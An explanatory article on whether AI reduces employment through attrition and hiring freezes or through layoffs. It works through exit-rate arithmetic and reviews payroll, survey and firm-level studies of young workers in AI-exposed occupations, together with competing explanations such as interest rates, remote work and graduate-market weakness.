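# Attrition versus layoffs as the path by which AI displaces workers

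## How an occupation loses jobs

An employer can shrink its workforce through attrition, by leaving posts empty as people quit, retire or move on, or through layoffs, by dismissing people for reasons other than their conduct. Most shrinking workforces involve both. Labour economists have studied how much each contributes for decades, mainly in recessions and in industries that lost jobs to imports or new machinery. The same question arose for office work after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (an AI system trained on text that can write, summarise and program). If such systems reduce demand for programmers or bookkeepers, the loss can fall on the people who hold those jobs or on those who would have been hired next.

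When demand for an occupation falls, its incumbents are the people already employed in it, and its entrants are the people, usually young, who are seeking a first job in it. A displaced worker is an incumbent who has held a job for some years and loses it through a layoff or plant closure. Both incumbents and entrants can suffer scarring, economists' term for a loss of earnings, health or status that lasts long after the event that caused it. Displaced workers can usually name the employer responsible, which entrants can't do when the jobs they would have taken were never advertised.

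### Hires, quits, retirements and layoffs

Employment in one year follows from employment in the year before by simple bookkeeping:

employment next year = employment this year − separations + hires

A separation is any end of a job, whether by quit, retirement, layoff or dismissal for cause. *Labor market flows in the cross section and over time* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2011) applies the same identity to a single workplace, with separate terms for quits and layoffs because an employer decides on layoffs but has little control over quits.

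American figures on these flows come largely from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. Under BLS's *Data Definitions*, a hire is any addition to the payroll, including a worker recalled after a layoff of more than seven days. A quit is a voluntary departure, but retirements are counted under "other separations", along with deaths, disability and transfers to other sites, so the quits figure leaves out part of attrition. That omission is small on average. Davis and colleagues put all "other separations" at about half a percent of employment in a quarter. "Layoffs and discharges" covers eliminated positions, but also firings for cause and the end of seasonal jobs, so it includes some workers whom the employer soon replaced.

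People can leave an occupation without leaving work. *Occupational separations*, by the BLS economists Wolf and Lockard (2018), counts both workers who transfer to another occupation and workers who leave the labour force, often to retire. The net change in an occupation is the number of people who enter it, from other occupations or from outside the labour force, minus those two groups. These categories don't depend on why people left, so a typist who becomes a receptionist after a layoff is a transfer, as is one who wanted a change. Attrition depends on a narrower number, the exit rate, which is the share of an occupation's workers who leave it voluntarily in a year.

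### The ceiling on attrition

Call the exit rate *a*, and let *d* be the rate at which the number of workers that employers want falls each year. An occupation that starts the year with *E* workers loses *aE* of them without anyone's being dismissed, which leaves (1 − *a*)*E*. Employers want (1 − *d*)*E*. The difference is what they have to hire:

hires = (1 − *d*)*E* − (1 − *a*)*E* = (*a* − *d*)*E*

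As long as *d* is below *a*, employers still hire and don't need to lay anyone off. When *d* equals *a*, hiring stops. When *d* is above *a*, hiring stays at zero and employers have to lay off (*d* − *a*)*E* people.

An occupation with *E* workers and an annual exit rate of *a* must hire *aE* people a year to keep employment constant. If employment declines at an annual rate of *d*, hiring falls by the fraction *d*/*a*. A 4% decline therefore halves hiring when the exit rate is 8%, and cuts it by four-fifths when the exit rate is 5%. A modest fall in demand hurts entrants most in occupations that people rarely leave.

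In a hypothetical occupation of 100,000 people with an exit rate of 8%, demand falls by 4% a year in one case and 15% a year in the other.

| Year | Demand −4%: leavers | Hires | Employment at year end | Demand −15%: leavers | Layoffs | Employment at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 96,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 85,000 |
| 2 | 7,680 | 3,840 | 92,160 | 6,800 | 5,950 | 72,250 |
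| 3 | 7,373 | 3,686 | 88,474 | 5,780 | 5,058 | 61,413 |
| 4 | 7,078 | 3,539 | 84,935 | 4,913 | 4,299 | 52,201 |

In the slow case, annual hires drop from 8,000 to 4,000 in the first year. After four years, employment has fallen about 15% without any layoffs, and employers have hired about 15,000 people, 53% fewer than the 32,000 they would have hired in a stable occupation.

In the fast case, employers hire nobody and lay off 7,000 people in the first year. Attrition continues, and over the four years it accounts for about 25,500 of the 47,800 jobs lost, slightly more than half. Entrants fare worse than in the slow case because hiring stops completely, and incumbents also suffer because of the layoffs.

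The number of layoffs also depends on how fast employment falls. In the table, a 15% fall requires no layoffs if it takes four years and 7,000 if it takes one.

Davis and colleagues describe a standard economic model in which each firm faces a constant quit rate and lays workers off only when it needs to shrink faster than that. In the model, a mild recession moves many firms from growth to roughly zero, which causes a large drop in hiring but few extra layoffs. Layoffs jump in a deep recession because many firms at once need to cut jobs faster than workers quit.

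Davis and colleagues analysed American workplace records from 2001 to 2010 and found that quits made up the larger share of separations at workplaces that shrank by less than 20% in a quarter, while layoffs dominated at those that shrank faster. Firms kept hiring at every rate of decline, presumably because some of the people who left did work that still needed doing. Earlier research on France, which they cite, found that employers there adjusted their workforce mainly by changing how many people they hired, even when they were contracting. They leave open why the two countries differ.

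### Leaving a firm and leaving an occupation

The ceiling of 20% shrinkage a quarter for a firm does not apply to an occupation, because many of the people who quit a firm do the same work somewhere else.

Suppose that each year 12 of every 100 workers in an occupation move to another employer within it, and 8 leave the occupation. A single firm can then shrink by 20% in a year without layoffs if it replaces no one who leaves, because other firms hire more than half of its leavers. If every firm tries this at once, those 12 find no vacancies and stay in their jobs, so the occupation can shrink by only 8%. This is why job changes within an occupation create no net openings in BLS's *Occupational openings and separations*. The gap between the firm's rate and the occupation's may be wide. Wolf and Lockard cite a median job tenure of 4.2 years among American employees in 2016 and an average of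 11.7 jobs over thirty years in one long-running survey. They note that many job changes involve no change of occupation.

The exit rate also varies across occupations and over time. BLS finds that age and education affect occupational separations more than anything else, so an occupation full of people near retirement can shrink more without layoffs than one full of forty-year-olds. People's willingness to leave also depends on whether they have other options. Davis and colleagues found that quits fall when the economy is weak, especially at workplaces that are already contracting. In the example, a 6% fall in demand requires no layoffs if the exit rate is 8%. If nervous workers stay and the exit rate drops to 5%, the same fall in demand requires 1,000 layoffs in the first year.

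Economists call a labor market "low-hire, low-fire" when quits, hires and layoffs are all unusually rare. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* applies the phrase to the United States since 2023, where firms have kept their staff and cut back on recruitment. People with jobs are safe in such a market, but unemployed people struggle to find work because the job-finding rate (the share of unemployed people who find work in a given month) depends on how many posts employers are filling.

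### Why employers wait, and why they sometimes don't

The ceiling determines whether employers can avoid layoffs, but a firm well under it may still choose to dismiss people.

A hiring freeze mostly avoids the expense and disruption of a layoff. A layoff may involve severance pay and, in many countries, notice periods, consultation with unions or the risk of a legal claim. It also unsettles the remaining workers, and some of them, often the ones the firm most wants to keep, start looking for other jobs. The firm also loses some of what the dismissed workers knew about its customers or ageing software. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) points out that a freeze needs no announcement or consultation, and that there is nobody to push back.

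Employers also have a reason to wait. An employer who isn't sure what AI will be able to do next year can reverse a hiring freeze by advertising a post, but reversing a layoff is expensive. Suppose severance comes to a quarter of a year's pay, and finding and training a replacement costs three-quarters. An employer who dismisses someone and needs the role again a year later has spent all the pay it saved and gone without a year's work. Ahn and Carollo (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that low hiring and low firing may be a response to uncertainty about both the economy and what language models can do. If they are right, some of the present calm depends on that uncertainty, and employers who become confident that the technology works could begin to hire more or lay off more.

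Neely reports that the AI company Anthropic interviewed 58 of its American business customers. Two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. These were customers talking to their supplier, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But the Federal Reserve (2025) heard something similar from its business contacts. More of its districts reported employers holding down headcount through hiring freezes, replacement-only hiring and attrition than through layoffs.

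About a third of the job reductions described in Anthropic's interviews came from posts left empty after resignations. Most came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. This second kind of loss isn't strictly attrition, because the workforce doesn't shrink, but it affects people entering the occupation in much the same way.

Hiring freezes do harm that appears later, because a firm that protects its existing know-how by avoiding layoffs may also stop developing more. Neely describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the database themselves with AI. But juniors learn to question results by writing such queries and defending them.

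Employers turn to layoffs when attrition is too slow or does not remove the jobs they want to cut. Attrition saves money only as fast as people leave, and a company short of cash may not last that long. A firm that wants to close its translation department and expand its sales team cannot count on the translators to resign, and the salespeople may go first. Davis and colleagues discuss a model in which workers leave struggling employers for better offers, so that a weak firm has to keep hiring replacements even as it shrinks, and they find signs of this in the American data. Because firms cannot choose who resigns, a reorganisation that abolishes whole teams tends to involve layoffs even where total headcount barely changes. Investors can also push firms towards layoffs, because a large cut on a single day visibly commits the firm to lower costs, while a gradual fall in headcount is much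 harder to present as a decision.

### Why young workers' jobs can collapse by arithmetic

In the slow case, demand falls 4% a year. If everyone enters the occupation at 22 and people of all ages leave at the same rate, about 28,400 of the 100,000 workers have less than four years' experience when the decline begins. Four years later, that group has fallen 53%, to about 13,300. The number with four or more years' experience is still 71,600, because it depends on hiring from before the decline.

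Demand in this example fell for the occupation as a whole. Employment halved at ages 22 to 25 and stayed flat at older ages because young workers are the ones who enter through hiring. These figures don't show that a new technology replaced junior work in particular, though a researcher could easily read them that way.

*Looking for the Ladder*, by Iscenko and Curto Millet, gives a starker example. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in the question, but anyone can check the arithmetic. They imagine a profession with equal numbers at every age from 22 to 65, which stops hiring for a year and lays nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so employment in the 22 to 25 age band falls by 25%. Every older band loses one year's worth of people at the top, gains one at the bottom, and stays level.

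The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which found in American payroll records that young workers in AI-exposed occupations have lost ground while their older colleagues have not, and that reduced hiring explains this. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* likewise traces the fall mainly to fewer people entering work from outside the labour force. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general hiring slowdown could hit exposed occupations harder, since more of their workers need a degree and so start work at 22 or later. They reply that firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers beyond the rate at which their numbers are normally replenished, which is not true of other groups. They also find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree,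 and among 18-to-21-year-olds, for whom exposed and unexposed jobs depend on new hires to a more similar extent.

This is a good answer to the claim that exposed occupations merely rely more on graduates, but a weaker answer to the broader worry. Any occupation that shrinks by attrition hires fewer people than it loses, whatever the cause and whichever tasks have gone. Evidence that AI had replaced junior work specifically would have to show employers turning away beginners while still recruiting experienced people from outside at about the old rate.

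### What an AI exposure score measures

The arithmetic also doesn't show whether AI caused the fall in demand. Researchers rarely observe this directly, so they compare occupations by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or how much people already use AI for those tasks.

Researchers usually start with O*NET, an American database that breaks each occupation into tasks. A widely used set of scores, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, uses ratings from OpenAI's model GPT-4 of how susceptible each task is to a language model. Researchers combine these ratings into one number per occupation, sort the occupations into five groups by exposure, and compare employment changes across the groups. A second approach measures how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index records what share of queries to Anthropic's model Claude concern each task, and separates queries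 that hand the task over from those in which the person and the model work on it together. Ahn and Carollo keep their exposure scores fixed and add a monthly measure of adoption, the share of job advertisements that list AI skills.

These measures can rank the same occupation differently. According to a review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, several clerical and office occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. The exposure ranking may be more useful for predicting future job losses, but low current use is a reason to look for causes other than AI when explaining last year's clerical job losses.

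Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant labour as ways in which exposed occupations may differ from the rest. Iscenko and Curto Millet favour interest rates as the explanation, which began to rise sharply in March 2022. By their count, about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They regard these industries as the most sensitive to the cost of capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using a separate measure of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates, and found that exposed occupations were on the whole less sensitive, because trades like construction react strongly to rates and have little exposure to language models. They acknowledge that their measure comes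 from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work.

Even a perfect exposure score would not determine whether AI raises or lowers employment in an occupation. If AI lets each worker produce 10% more and customers buy 6% more at the lower price, employers need about 3.6% fewer workers. If customers buy 15% more, employers need about 4.5% more workers. The *d* in the earlier formula depends on both the productivity gain and how much more customers buy, but an exposure score is informative only about the productivity gain.

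Finally, each score applies to a whole occupation, so a bookkeeper whose employer has never bought an AI tool has the same score as one whose employer automated the ledgers last spring. If both lose their jobs, researchers can't use the score to tell the two cases apart. Employers could explain the difference, but Brookings warns against relying on their accounts, because a chief executive can look better by attributing a hiring freeze or layoffs to AI than by admitting to having hired too many people in 2021.

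## Young workers in AI-exposed occupations since 2022

Since 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people into AI-exposed occupations but, according to most of the evidence, have not dismissed more of them. Economists using payrolls, government employment records, household surveys and online résumés mostly agree on this, but they disagree about how large the decline is and how much of it AI caused.

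### The ADP payroll data

ADP runs payrolls for American firms that employ more than 26 million people. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using the GPT-4 task ratings, and count the workers of each age in each fifth.

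Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15%. Earlier versions of the study led with figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't directly comparable with these shortfalls.

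Experienced workers show no such gap. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew about 10%. Total employment in the panel rose about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth grew about 4%, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workforce and their losses have little effect on the total. But exposed occupations employed 57% of these young workers in November 2022, and the decline there offset all of the age group's job growth in other occupations.

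The employment losses also vary with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations in which people mostly delegate tasks to Claude from those in which they mostly work alongside it. In occupations one standard deviation higher in delegation, employment growth was about 10% lower at ages 22 to 25 and about 4% lower at 26 to 30, with no measurable difference after 40. Among young workers, there was no such association for working alongside Claude. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since there is no obvious reason why rising interest rates would reduce young workers' employment more in occupations where people delegate tasks to Claude.

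Pay has hardly changed, with little difference by AI exposure in either base salaries or starting pay for young recruits. Iscenko and Curto Millet would expect wages to respond too if AI were reducing demand for workers. But employers are slow to cut salaries, and the ADP figures leave out bonuses and equity, which matter most in the well-paid exposed occupations.

### Hires and separations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears in the ADP records at a firm that didn't employ them the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from a firm's records. They divide each twelve-month total by the group's headcount a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 across ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth, but hiring rates diverged. People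 turning 26 or moving to a different kind of occupation don't explain the gap, because neither flow changed much.

These payroll figures count resignations and dismissals together as separations. People resign less in a weak market, so layoffs could have risen while total separations fell. Household surveys give better evidence on layoffs because they identify people who had a job last month and are unemployed this month. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used the government's monthly Current Population Survey and found no increase in young people moving from exposed jobs into unemployment. They also found no pattern by exposure among workers aged 25 to 55. Ahn and Carollo, using the same survey, found that job-loss rates have changed by similar amounts across exposure groups since language models arrived. The exception so far is California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues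 note that unemployment claims there may indicate more layoffs among exposed graduates.

The Dallas analysis shows the drop in entry. Among people aged 20 to 24, the share working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Atkinson and Yamco also tracked the share of people entering the labour force who found work in their first month. Among the young, that rate has fallen by more than three percentage points since November 2023 for the most exposed occupations, but held steady for the least exposed.

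The two survey studies have different results for people who are already unemployed. Ahn and Carollo found that job-finding rates fell most for highly exposed workers in industries that have adopted AI. These workers also now move between employers less often. Atkinson and Yamco found that unemployed young people from exposed occupations fared about as well as everyone else. Neither result is much evidence about people who couldn't get into an exposed occupation in the first place, because the survey records an unemployed person's last occupation. For example, a computer science graduate who never gets a programming job, works as a waiter and then loses that job is recorded as an unemployed waiter.

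Government records that link workers to employers avoid some of these problems. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau study, uses them to compare industries within each state by AI exposure. Employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and stayed stable in less exposed industries. The study also found attrition in backfill hires, the ones that replace somebody who has left. For young workers, these dropped abruptly at the time of ChatGPT's release compared with older workers in the same industries.

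### Employers that adopted AI

None of these comparisons shows whether the employers that stopped hiring were using AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) addresses this question with LinkedIn résumés covering more than 280,000 American firms and almost 200 million job advertisements. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms met this definition, making up under 4% of the sample but about 16% of its employment.

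Junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to 2022, then fell about 9% relative to it over six quarters, starting in early 2023. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. The relative decline in junior employment remains when juniors are compared with seniors at the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm at once. After 2023, adopters' advertisements for junior jobs were also less likely to list tasks that AI can do, while advertisements for senior jobs showed no similar change.

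Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the fall in junior employment at AI-adopting firms came mainly from a substantial drop in hiring. Juniors at these firms left less often than juniors elsewhere, which partly offset the drop, and promotions rose only slightly.

This comparison between firms comes closer to causal evidence than anything based on exposure scores, but firms that recruit AI specialists differ in other ways from firms that don't. The measure also misses employers whose staff use chatbots informally, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small. And the comparison can't show how many of the juniors whom adopters turned away found similar jobs elsewhere, so the 9% doesn't apply to the whole economy.

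### Graduates with exposed degrees

The Census Bureau paper *Graduating into Disruption* (September 2026) tracks new bachelor's graduates into any job, including those outside their field. It scores each major's AI exposure by the jobs its graduates used to enter, then compares successive graduating classes. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of the most exposed majors became about 5 percentage points less likely to have any job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell about 13%.

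According to the paper, as quoted in Hill (2026), *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, fewer of these graduates started in information and professional services, and more started in shops, hotels and restaurants. The gaps narrow with time since graduation, partly because these cohorts switch jobs more often, but employment and earnings hadn't fully recovered by the end of the data.

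Everyone in this sample has a degree, so a general slump in demand for graduates would tend to hurt all majors, as would the damage that pandemic schooling did to a whole generation. Neither easily explains a gap between majors. The collapse of technology hiring after 2022 could explain it, because it hit some majors much harder than others. Hill points out that the most exposed group's earnings had begun to weaken before ChatGPT, and concludes that the study can't determine how much of the damage AI caused.

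### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a larger figure in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if earlier growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the researchers believe the missing workers were never hired.

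The estimate extends the 2005–2019 growth trend to the present. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that employers would have created if the trend had continued.

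The estimated shortfall depends on which years are used to set the trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) put it at 2.3 million jobs by extending the hiring patterns of 2010 to 2019, possibly for a slightly different set of industries. Those years were one long recovery, whereas the period from 2005 includes the deep recession of 2008 and 2009. Neither trend accounts for the possibility that growth would have slowed anyway.

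A shortfall in headcount also doesn't show whether employers hired fewer workers or laid more off. The flow studies above make it plausible that these workers were never hired. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may account for part of the gap.

### What happened before ChatGPT

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) says in a note on the August revision that its results are descriptive and can't yet show how much of the employment gap AI caused. The biggest problem for an AI explanation is that hiring began to fall too early to fit it.

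Iscenko and Curto Millet show from online job advertisements that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says junior hiring began to decline about six months before the release and infers that something else was responsible. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) goes back to 2018 and finds that advertisements for exposed and less exposed occupations began to diverge before 2022. The gap shows no clear additional break after ChatGPT's release and stops growing after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior jobs have moved roughly in parallel.

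Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that employers could have reacted so fast. For young software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the fall they examined had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let other companies build on ChatGPT's technology in March of that year, and released its version for large businesses in August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau they planned to use AI in their production within six months.

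Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers acted on expectations about AI. A firm that thinks software will do a job in two years has a reason not to fill the post now, especially if dismissing someone later would be expensive. Hiring can then fall before the technology is ready. They have no direct test of this, and they add that if employers overestimated AI, the fall may be temporary. Expectations could explain a quick response in early 2023, but not why vacancies peaked in the spring of 2022, when hardly any employer was thinking about chatbots.

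Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) control for changes in employment at each firm in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* and find that the decline in employment among exposed young workers becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They concede that other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 fits what is known about business adoption of AI much better than an earlier one.

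Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a stronger case against pandemic over-hiring as the explanation. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020. By November 2022 this relative employment had returned to roughly its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen about 17 points below that. If employers were only reversing pandemic hiring, the decline should have stopped near the 2018–2019 level. The researchers also find a similar gap when they exclude technology firms or computer occupations, where over-hiring was most notorious.

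They also argue that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because employment responds slowly to changes in hiring. In the earlier example of an occupation shrinking by 4% a year, nearly all the drop in hiring comes in the first year, but the number of inexperienced workers keeps falling for four years. The gap in job advertisements can therefore stay level while the gap in young people's employment grows, and a drop in hiring in 2022 or 2023 could still be reducing employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in 2026. Young people change jobs often, which would shorten the lag. If the employment gap is still growing at the end of 2027, an early drop in hiring will no longer explain it.

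### Interest rates and remote work

The table gives Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates of how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. Each row after the first compares occupations that are similar in the respect named.

| Controls | Firms observed since 2018 (percentage points) | 95% range | Firms observed since 2021 (percentage points) |
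|---|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 | −5.1 |

Controlling for interest rates changes almost nothing, although the control relies on the pre-2020 measure of rate sensitivity, whose shortcomings the authors acknowledge. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young employment through mid-2025, but finds no evidence that it explains the rapid drop in hires. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no difference between AI-adopting firms and other firms in how junior employment responds to surprise changes in interest rates. Higher rates were probably part of the reason exposed occupations fared worse, but not the main one.

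Comparing occupations within the same firm is a stricter method because it removes the effect of shocks that hit the whole firm, such as a change in interest rates or a bad product. The ADP results are less robust under this method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now estimate a relative fall of about 7% for the most exposed fifth and 11% for the next. When they apply the tighter sample rules from their 2025 version, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is about 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under those same rules, it was about 11% before they improved how they match job titles to occupations. The estimate for the next fifth held up.

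Two teams have run nearly the same test of whether remote work accounts for the apparent effect of AI, and they got opposite results. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that remote work hurts beginners, who learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and that it explains much of what others attribute to AI. In their data from professional profiles and job advertisements, AI exposure stops predicting a fall in the junior share of new hires once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on ADP's payroll data and found that remote work stops mattering while AI exposure matters more.

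The ADP version of this test examines whether employers have turned away beginners in particular or simply hired fewer people. For each additional standard deviation of AI exposure, considered alone, the junior share of new hires fell by about half a percentage point between 2019 and 2022, and by about one point between 2019 and 2025. These declines could indicate a shift away from beginners, but the same calculation shows a difference of 0.43 points between 2018 and 2019, well before ChatGPT's release, so part of the movement may be noise.

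Remote work could also confound the comparison between firms that adopted generative AI and those that didn't, because firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt it. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm wouldn't remove the effect of remote work if it affected only juniors. Still, junior employment at adopters kept pace with that at other firms until the end of 2022, more than two years after the shift to remote work. If remote work were the cause, junior employment at adopters would probably have fallen behind sooner.

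### The education control

Of the controls, education reduces the payroll estimate the most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts it from about 18 points to 9, and adding the other controls lowers it to 8, which is no longer statistically significant. In the panel that starts in 2021, little more than a quarter of the original estimate remains.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that controlling for degrees may remove part of the effect they want to measure. Language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, so AI should replace beginners first in occupations that demand a degree. The researchers regard 18 and 9 as the ends of a range. The higher figure is better if the share of graduates in an occupation mostly indicates work that AI can do, and the lower is better if it mostly reflects separate troubles in the graduate job market, such as disrupted schooling.

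These readings are hard to distinguish in the data because exposure and education overlap so heavily. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. With all the controls included, the estimate is compatible both with no effect and with one as large as the original 18 points. The loss of statistical significance therefore reflects imprecision and doesn't show that the effect is zero.

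Among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed. A slump in demand for graduates wouldn't predict that pattern. Among occupations in which more than 70% have degrees, however, young employment declined generally and exposure mattered much less. The Census study of majors finds large differences among graduates, but it groups them by field of study and can't separate the effect of AI from that of the technology slump.

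Some of the graduates' trouble finding work also began long before AI. All4Ed (2026), an education advocacy group, cites Cleveland Fed research showing that college graduates' job-finding rate has been falling for decades. That decline has narrowed the unemployment gap between young graduates and young people with only a high school education to its smallest since the late 1970s.

### A general hiring slowdown

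William Rodgers and Alice Kassens offer a simpler explanation in the St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), which is that hiring has slowed across the economy and this affects people entering the workforce first. According to CIO Dive, they found that the employment rate of 18-to-24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, mostly because more of them were looking for work without finding it. Employment among people aged 25 to 64 remained largely stable.

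Fast Company Middle East reports that Rodgers and Kassens attribute a rise of 2.9 percentage points in this group's unemployment rate to a general shortage of openings and 1.1 points to employers' growing preference for people with AI skills. The St. Louis Fed post on this work describes AI as raising the bar for young entrants in a market that was slowing anyway.

The split may understate AI's part because it measures that part by employers' demand for AI skills, not by any drop in the number of workers they need. If a company gives its junior work to a chatbot and never advertises the posts, the split would attribute the missing posts to the shortage of openings rather than to AI.

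A slowdown can also change whom employers choose. In a model by Forsythe (2022), firms hire all applicants when workers are scarce, but only experienced ones in a downturn, when each vacancy draws many applicants. Beginners then lose out even though junior work itself has not changed. A falling junior share of hires is therefore an expected result of either AI or an ordinary weak labor market.

A general slowdown explains the difference between occupations less well. If every employer had become choosier, young cashiers and warehouse workers should have suffered alongside young programmers, but in the ADP data, employment of young workers in less exposed occupations grew about 10%. However, Berger (2026), in *More hiring. More layoffs. Why you should be doing more of both*, finds that the market has worsened for young people at every level of education, which fits a broad slowdown better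 than a technology aimed at office work. Both findings could be true if a weak market hurt young workers everywhere and something else, plausibly AI, made conditions worse in exposed occupations.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Several research groups have found little or no effect of AI on employment. According to Ahn and Carollo, the Yale Budget Lab found no relationship between AI exposure and recent changes in employment or unemployment, and the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, reached the same conclusion. EIG's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* acknowledges that something is hurting the job market for young people but argues that AI is unlikely to be the cause. EPI's *Class of 2026* attributes young graduates' difficulties to a low rate of hiring and reports no large AI-related losses in high-technology industries. In *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*,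 Athreya (2026), the New York Fed's research director, describes the effects on hiring as muted so far.

The studies of total employment conflict with the payroll evidence less than they seem to. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points if every young person missing from exposed occupations had become unemployed. Using a different method, Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models have raised the rate of unemployment that persists in normal times by about 0.2 percentage points, with considerable uncertainty. Changes of that size would be hard to detect in broad statistics.

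National surveys are a more serious challenge to the size of the ADP estimate. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at ages 22 to 25 was about 13 points in ADP's data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, it was about 2 points and not clearly different from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the discrepancy to particular industries. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, exposed young workers gained 25 points relative to unexposed ones in the survey but lost 7 in ADP's data.

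The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which explains some of the difference. Young people who would once have joined ADP's clients, which tend to be large, may also have gone to hospitals, schools or small new firms. In that case the loss of office jobs is real, but the 19% figure overstates how much work exposed young people have lost overall.

The strongest evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used detailed records to study workers and workplaces that had adopted AI chatbots. Iscenko and Curto Millet summarise the effects on earnings and hours as "precise zeros", meaning the estimates rule out all but small changes, and report that adopting workplaces neither created nor destroyed jobs at an unusual rate. Earnings and hours describe people who already have jobs, so they wouldn't show a hiring freeze, though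 the workplace results are harder to dismiss. Early-career employment did fall in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison indicates that AI wasn't responsible.

By contrast, Hosseini and Lichtinger cite work on the United Kingdom by Bouke Klein Teeselink and colleagues among the studies that link generative AI to falling junior employment. In a comment under Iscenko and Curto Millet's essay, a contributor to a British study says that more exposed jobs saw less hiring even within the same firm, which would make interest rates an unlikely explanation. The commenter also says that the Danish data run only to 2024. That limit matters if the American effect became clear only that year.

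### Signs of recovery

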